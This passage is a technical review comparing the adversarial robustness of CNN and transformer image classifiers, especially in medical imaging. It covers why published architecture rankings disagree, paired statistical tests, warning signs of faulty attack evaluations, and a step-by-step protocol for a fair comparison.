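Better training raised each network's accuracy under attack by 11 to 14 points. With the best training and a convolutional stem, the CNN, ConvNeXt-T, led the transformer, ViT-S, by only 1.4 points under this L∞ limit. ViT-S led by two points under an L2 limit that neither network was trained against.

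Some comparisons still favour transformers. *EasyRobust* (2025), a toolkit with its own ImageNet benchmark, reports that adversarially trained ViTs did better than CNNs at 4/255. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, a large Swin transformer kept 62.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 60.1% for a ConvNeXt of almost the same size, a difference of 22 images in a test set of 1,000.

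The case for transformers is stronger on damaged images. Bai's group gave ResNet-50 the best training they could find, but DeiT-S still had a lower error score on ImageNet-C (48.0 compared with 52.3). Newer CNNs may have closed this gap. Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022) found in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest* that ConvNeXt could match or sometimes beat transformers on images unlike the training set, and saw no clear winner.

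### Replacing a ResNet in a medical system

Replacing an ordinarily trained ResNet with an ordinarily trained transformer is unlikely to stop an attacker who has the new network's weights and can change pixels by several steps out of 255. The evidence better supports adversarially training the existing ResNet. In Ghaffari Laleh's kidney experiment, adversarial training lowered performance on clean slides by 0.6 points and protected the classifier better than an ordinary ViT did, though only against very small pixel changes.

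Changing the architecture may help if the attacker's surrogate model has a different one. Attacks computed on MobileNetV3 left Hasan's compressed Swin-Tiny with 81.0% accuracy. *Understanding Robustness of Transformers for Image Classification* (2021) found that attacks did not transfer between ViTs and ResNets in either direction. But an attacker can switch to a transformer surrogate. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* reports over 91% success for attacks transferred between ViTs, though its lack of fine-tuning probably inflated that figure.

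A hospital might still choose a transformer for its accuracy or its resistance to image damage. In MedMNIST-C, for example, ViT-B/16 had the lowest error of the five networks on damaged images. The hospital would then need to adversarially train the transformer too, and Singh's results suggest starting from pretrained weights. It would also need to check that the model runs fast enough. On an ordinary processor, Hasan's compressed Swin-Tiny took 103 milliseconds per image, while the compressed MobileNetV3 took 11.

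## Why published rankings disagree, and how to make a fair comparison

Many published rankings are based on a few networks and one set of images. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 16 peer-reviewed papers from 2018 to 2021 on attacks against chest X-ray classifiers. Nine reduced the diagnosis to two classes, nine tested only one architecture, and all 16 used a single chest X-ray dataset. Only five considered an attacker without full access to the network. The review's summary table lists MobileNet for one paper and Xception for none.

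### Two architectures on three X-ray datasets

Ghamizi and colleagues then ran their own tests on seven networks, each of which scores an X-ray for 18 findings. Six are DenseNet121s trained on different X-ray collections. The seventh is a ResNet50 trained on the same combined collection as one of the DenseNets, so only that pair can be used to compare architectures. They drew 5,120 test images from each of three datasets (ChestX-ray14, CheXpert and PadChest) and attacked them with 25 steps of PGD at 1/255.

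Because an X-ray can show several findings at once, the group measured how far the network's most probable findings overlap with the true ones:

accₖ = (number of findings in both the true top k and the predicted top k) / k

If two of the network's top three findings are also in the true top three, the network scores 67% for that image. The table gives the average scores under white-box attack.

| Test images | DenseNet121, top 1 | ResNet50, top 1 | DenseNet121, top 3 | ResNet50, top 3 |
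|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChestX-ray14 | 4.8% | 3.3% | 32.1% | 22.3% |
| CheXpert | 5.6% | 2.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% |
| PadChest | 8.6% | 11.4% | 37.7% | 39.3% |

DenseNet121 is ahead on ChestX-ray14 and ResNet50 is ahead on PadChest. On CheXpert, the order depends on whether one counts only the top finding (top-1) or the top three. The top-1 gaps are too large to be due to chance in the choice of test images.

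The ranking of the six DenseNets also depended on how much the attacker knew. On ChestX-ray14 images, the network trained on PadChest had the best top-3 score under white-box attack, at 34.9%, compared with 32.1% for the network trained on the combined collection. Under transfer attacks from the other DenseNets, the network trained on the combined collection scored higher, averaging 36.3% compared with 35.2% for the PadChest network.

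In another test, the group pushed each network towards findings that rarely occur together, such as infiltration and a collapsed lung, because these errors may be more dangerous. A network trained on a pneumonia dataset had the worst accuracy of the six networks, 0% for both top-1 and top-3, but also the lowest squared error, which would rank it as the most robust. The two measures can disagree because squared error measures how far the probabilities are from their targets, and a small shift in the probabilities can reorder the findings without changing that distance much.

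These figures are better evidence that rankings are unstable than that either architecture is stronger. The tables give no top-1 accuracy for unaltered images, and many of the networks may have scored poorly before the attack. For an X-ray with a single finding, picking one of the 18 findings at random would be right about 5.6% of the time. For three of the six DenseNets, the white-box attack even left a higher top-1 accuracy than any transfer attack did. The top-3 score is also ambiguous for an X-ray with one finding, because the definition does not specify which two absent findings complete its "true top three".

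Rankings on simpler images can also change with the dataset. In *Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (2026), ResNet50 held up well on the CIFAR photographs, while MobileNet did well on handwritten digits.

### What changes along with the architecture

Ready-made networks often take images of different sizes, and larger images tend to make an architecture look more fragile. Ghamizi's group took its DenseNets from *TorchXRayVision* (2021), a software library whose DenseNet121 takes X-rays of 224 × 224 pixels and whose ResNet50 takes 512 × 512. If the group's ResNet50 was the library's version, it received 5.2 times as many pixels as the DenseNet121. By the square-root rule of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, that difference alone would make an attack with the same budget about 2.3 times as effective.

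Differences in pixel scaling can bias a test far more. In Keras, a popular software library, the standard versions of Inception v3, Xception and MobileNetV2 take pixel values from −1 to 1, while ResNet50 takes values that span the full 255 steps. If a researcher applies an ε of 0.01 directly to each network's input, the attack strength is 1.3/255 for the first three but only 0.01/255 for ResNet50, so ResNet50 would look almost immune.

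Pretrained weights can help or hurt an architecture's robustness, depending on the test. Public ImageNet weights made networks more vulnerable to transfer attacks on retinal photographs, but starting adversarial training from pretrained weights usually helps.

The training recipe alone can reverse a ranking. Bai and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S with four textured patches that covered at most a tenth of the photograph. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but DeiT-S had been trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 with none. When they retrained ResNet-50 with two of DeiT-S's augmentation methods, it reached 52.4%. One of the two, CutMix, pastes part of one training image into another, which resembles the attack.

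Giving both networks the same robust training can also shrink the gap between them. In *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026), small networks learned from a robust teacher. Under AutoAttack, ResNet-18 kept 52.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and MobileNetV2 kept 50.9%. On CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, they kept 28.5% and 27.7%. Training length matters too. Simon-Gabriel's group found that the last gains in clean accuracy can severely damage robustness, so an architecture that learns quickly may look fragile if every network trains for the same number of passes.

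A ranking by points lost can favour a network that gets fewer images right both before and after the attack, because the size of the loss depends partly on clean accuracy. High clean accuracy does not guarantee robustness. In *CAMEO* (2026), a study of skin-condition classifiers, the version with the highest clean accuracy (84.8%) kept only 8.5% under FGSM at a budget of 0.01, while another version with lower clean accuracy kept 27.2%. The budget applies to normalised pixels, so it may be only about half a brightness step.

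Finally, the same attack settings can produce a stronger attack on one network than on another. Croce and Hein ran their self-adjusting version of PGD on 43 networks trained to resist L∞ attacks. At the same budgets, average robust accuracy was 54.0% with the cross-entropy loss and 48.5% with their new loss. This 5.5-point difference is larger than many published gaps between architectures. If a loss works badly on a particular network, that network will look more robust than it is.

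### A four-point lead on 660 images

Suppose that two networks keep 72% and 68% accuracy under attack on 660 test images, the size of the test set in the skin-lesion benchmark. If each network had its own random sample of images, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √(0.72 × 0.28 / 660 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 660) ≈ 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −1 to 9 points. The first network could be nine points better or slightly worse.

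Most studies test both networks on the same images, though, which allows a more precise comparison. The attacker alters each image differently for each network, but the results still form pairs because they start from the same original. Images that both networks get right, or both get wrong, do not affect the difference. If b images survive only on the first network and c only on the second, then

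difference = (b − c) / n
SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

where n is the number of test images. Here the first network gets 475 images right and the second 449, so b − c is 26. The precision depends on how often the networks disagree.

| Images only the first gets right | Images only the second gets right | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 17 | 3.9 points | 1.7 to 6.2 |
| 113 | 87 | 3.9 points | −0.2 to 8.1 |

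McNemar's test, a standard paired test, calculates how often a split at least this uneven would occur if each disagreement were a coin toss. The probability is about 0.1% for 43 against 17, and 8% for 113 against 87. The same four-point lead can therefore be convincing or inconclusive, and readers can't tell which from two published accuracies alone. Researchers would have to publish b and c, or the result for every image.

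Medical imaging papers rarely test whether one method's lead over another is statistically significant. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a leading 2023 conference on medical imaging. More than 80% claimed that their method beat earlier ones, but only 13% of the classification papers ran such a test. The median test set had 500 images, and the median lead in accuracy was one percentage point. The researchers estimated that 86% of the classification papers had more than a 5% chance of making a false claim, and that supporting a one-point lead would take at least eight times as many test images. These estimates are for performance without an attack, but robust accuracy is also the share of test images classified correctly, so it is subject to the same sampling error.

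The simple formula for the confidence interval of a single accuracy fails near zero, where many robust accuracies lie. If a network labels one of 660 attacked images correctly, the formula gives an interval from −0.1% to 0.4%, although accuracy cannot be negative. The Wilson interval, one of the methods compared in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), gives 0.03% to 0.85%.

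All these intervals measure uncertainty about particular trained networks, which is what a hospital needs when it buys a finished classifier. André and colleagues distinguish this from uncertainty about the whole training procedure, which also depends on the random starting point, the training images and the settings. Researchers need to account for this wider uncertainty before claiming that Xception is more robust than ResNet50, because another training run could give a different result even on the same test images.

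If the robust accuracy of each architecture varies between runs with a standard deviation of s, and researchers train each one r times, the standard error from training alone is

SE = s × √(2/r)

If s is three points and each model is run once, the standard error of the difference is 4.2 points, more than the four-point lead. With five runs each, it falls to 1.9 points. The actual variation between runs differs widely between studies, and estimating it takes more than one run. It was tiny in Peng's ImageNet tests, but in Rodriguez's medical tests it was larger than some of the gaps between networks of different depths.

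### Signs of a faulty test

Some results are a reason to check the program before interpreting the ranking. The table is based mainly on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, and the likely causes come from the faulty tests described earlier.

| Warning sign | Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is higher under attack than without it | Label leaking, or different normalisation settings in the two tests | Compare labels image by image, with the same settings throughout |
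| The success rate stays flat or falls as the budget grows | Errors that existed before the attack, or too few steps | Measure accuracy at a budget of zero and at several larger ones |
| White-box FGSM does more damage than PGD | A bad step size or a programming error | Plot the loss after each PGD step |
| A transfer or query-based attack beats the white-box attack | Gradient masking | Inspect the images that only the weaker attack changed, and try another loss |
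| Doubling the number of steps raises the success rate | The attack stopped too early | Keep doubling until the rate levels off |
| Random noise does almost as much damage as the attack | Wrong pixel scaling, or a network that fails on any change | Pass unaltered images through the same program |

Another test is to run the attack with a very large budget. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every image the same plain grey, so no network can do better than guessing. If accuracy remains high, the attack is not working properly.

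Ghamizi's group reported one of these signs. Top-1 accuracy rose from 3.8% to 8.1% as the budget increased from 0.5/255 to 4/255, although top-3 accuracy fell from 34.6% to 13%, as expected. The group suggested that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. Alternatively, the top finding may usually have been wrong before the attack, so that changing the order of the findings sometimes moved the right one into first place.

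FGSM can legitimately beat PGD when the attack has to transfer to another model. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (2026) tested attacks computed on neural networks against classifiers that rely on hand-designed image features, and FGSM did more damage than PGD in all 32 comparisons. The warning therefore applies only to white-box tests.

Carlini's group warned that a defence could be ineffective even if its test passes every check, and advised researchers to look for attacks suited to the particular network.

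### A procedure for comparing the four architectures

The retinal OCT dataset would suit a fair comparison of ResNet50, Inception v3, Xception and MobileNetV2, because it has four classes and plenty of images.

1. **Choose the main measure in advance.** It could be robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, with equal numbers of test images per class. Split the data by patient, so that no one's scans appear in both training and test sets. If two networks disagree on a fifth of the images, a paired test needs about 1,000 images for an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference. A two-point difference needs about 4,000.

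2. **Give every network the same images.** Resize them all to 299 × 299 pixels, then repeat the experiment at 224 × 224 to see whether the order changes. *Brain Tumor Classifiers Under Attack* (2026) took a similar approach, testing its networks on full-sized and shrunken MRI scans, and the shrunken scans with and without augmentation. Build each network's pixel conversion into the network itself, so that the attack always works on the original 0–255 scale. Round the attacked images to whole steps and test them again, since a real attacker may have to save them as ordinary files.

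3. **Match the starting weights.** Use ImageNet weights from similar training recipes for all four architectures. If those are not available, train all four on ImageNet with one recipe, or start them all from random weights and accept lower clean accuracy.

4. **Give each architecture the same amount of tuning.** Allow each the same number of trials to find a good learning rate and training length, using validation images that are not in the test set. Keep the augmentation the same. Train each architecture five times with ordinary training and five times with adversarial training, for a total of 40 networks. MobileNetV2 has less than a fifth as many weights as the others, so add a widened version to help separate the effect of its design from that of its size.

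5. **Check clean accuracy first.** Compare it with the 25% that guessing would score, and look at each class separately. If one architecture does much worse than the rest, improve its training before attacking it. Do not discard the images on which the networks disagree, because this would leave only easy ones.

6. **Increase the attack in stages.** Start with random noise and FGSM, then run PGD from several random starting points with 20, 40 and 80 steps. Use budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8 out of 255, because a single large budget can hide differences between the networks.

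7. **Run AutoAttack on every network.** It was still a popular benchmark in 2026, when *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it on 1,024 images per network. Two of its four attacks normally aim at nine wrong classes in turn, so a task with four classes needs that setting lowered to three. For a two-class task, replace the loss that needs more classes with the difference between the two scores, and keep FAB and Square Attack.

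8. **Combine the attacks image by image.** Suppose that one attack fools a network on 50 of 100 images and another fools it on 30 different ones. The accuracies are 50% and 70%, but only 20 images survive both, so robust accuracy is 20%. Count an image as robust only if the network labels it correctly before the attack and after every attack.

9. **Test transfer separately.** Use each architecture as the surrogate against all four, including a separately trained copy of itself. Repeat the test with surrogates trained on other patients' scans. Report every combination, because an average can hide one surrogate that works especially well against one target.

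10. **Publish enough for others to repeat the test.** Report the results of all runs, confidence intervals, errors by class, and every setting of the attacks. The four architectures form six pairs, and testing each at the usual 5% threshold could give a false difference somewhere up to about a quarter of the time. A threshold of 0.8% per pair keeps the overall risk near 5%. Release the code, the trained weights and the label each network gave each image. Carlini's group notes that researchers who re-examined a set of defences published in 2018 spent five times as long rebuilding them as testing them.
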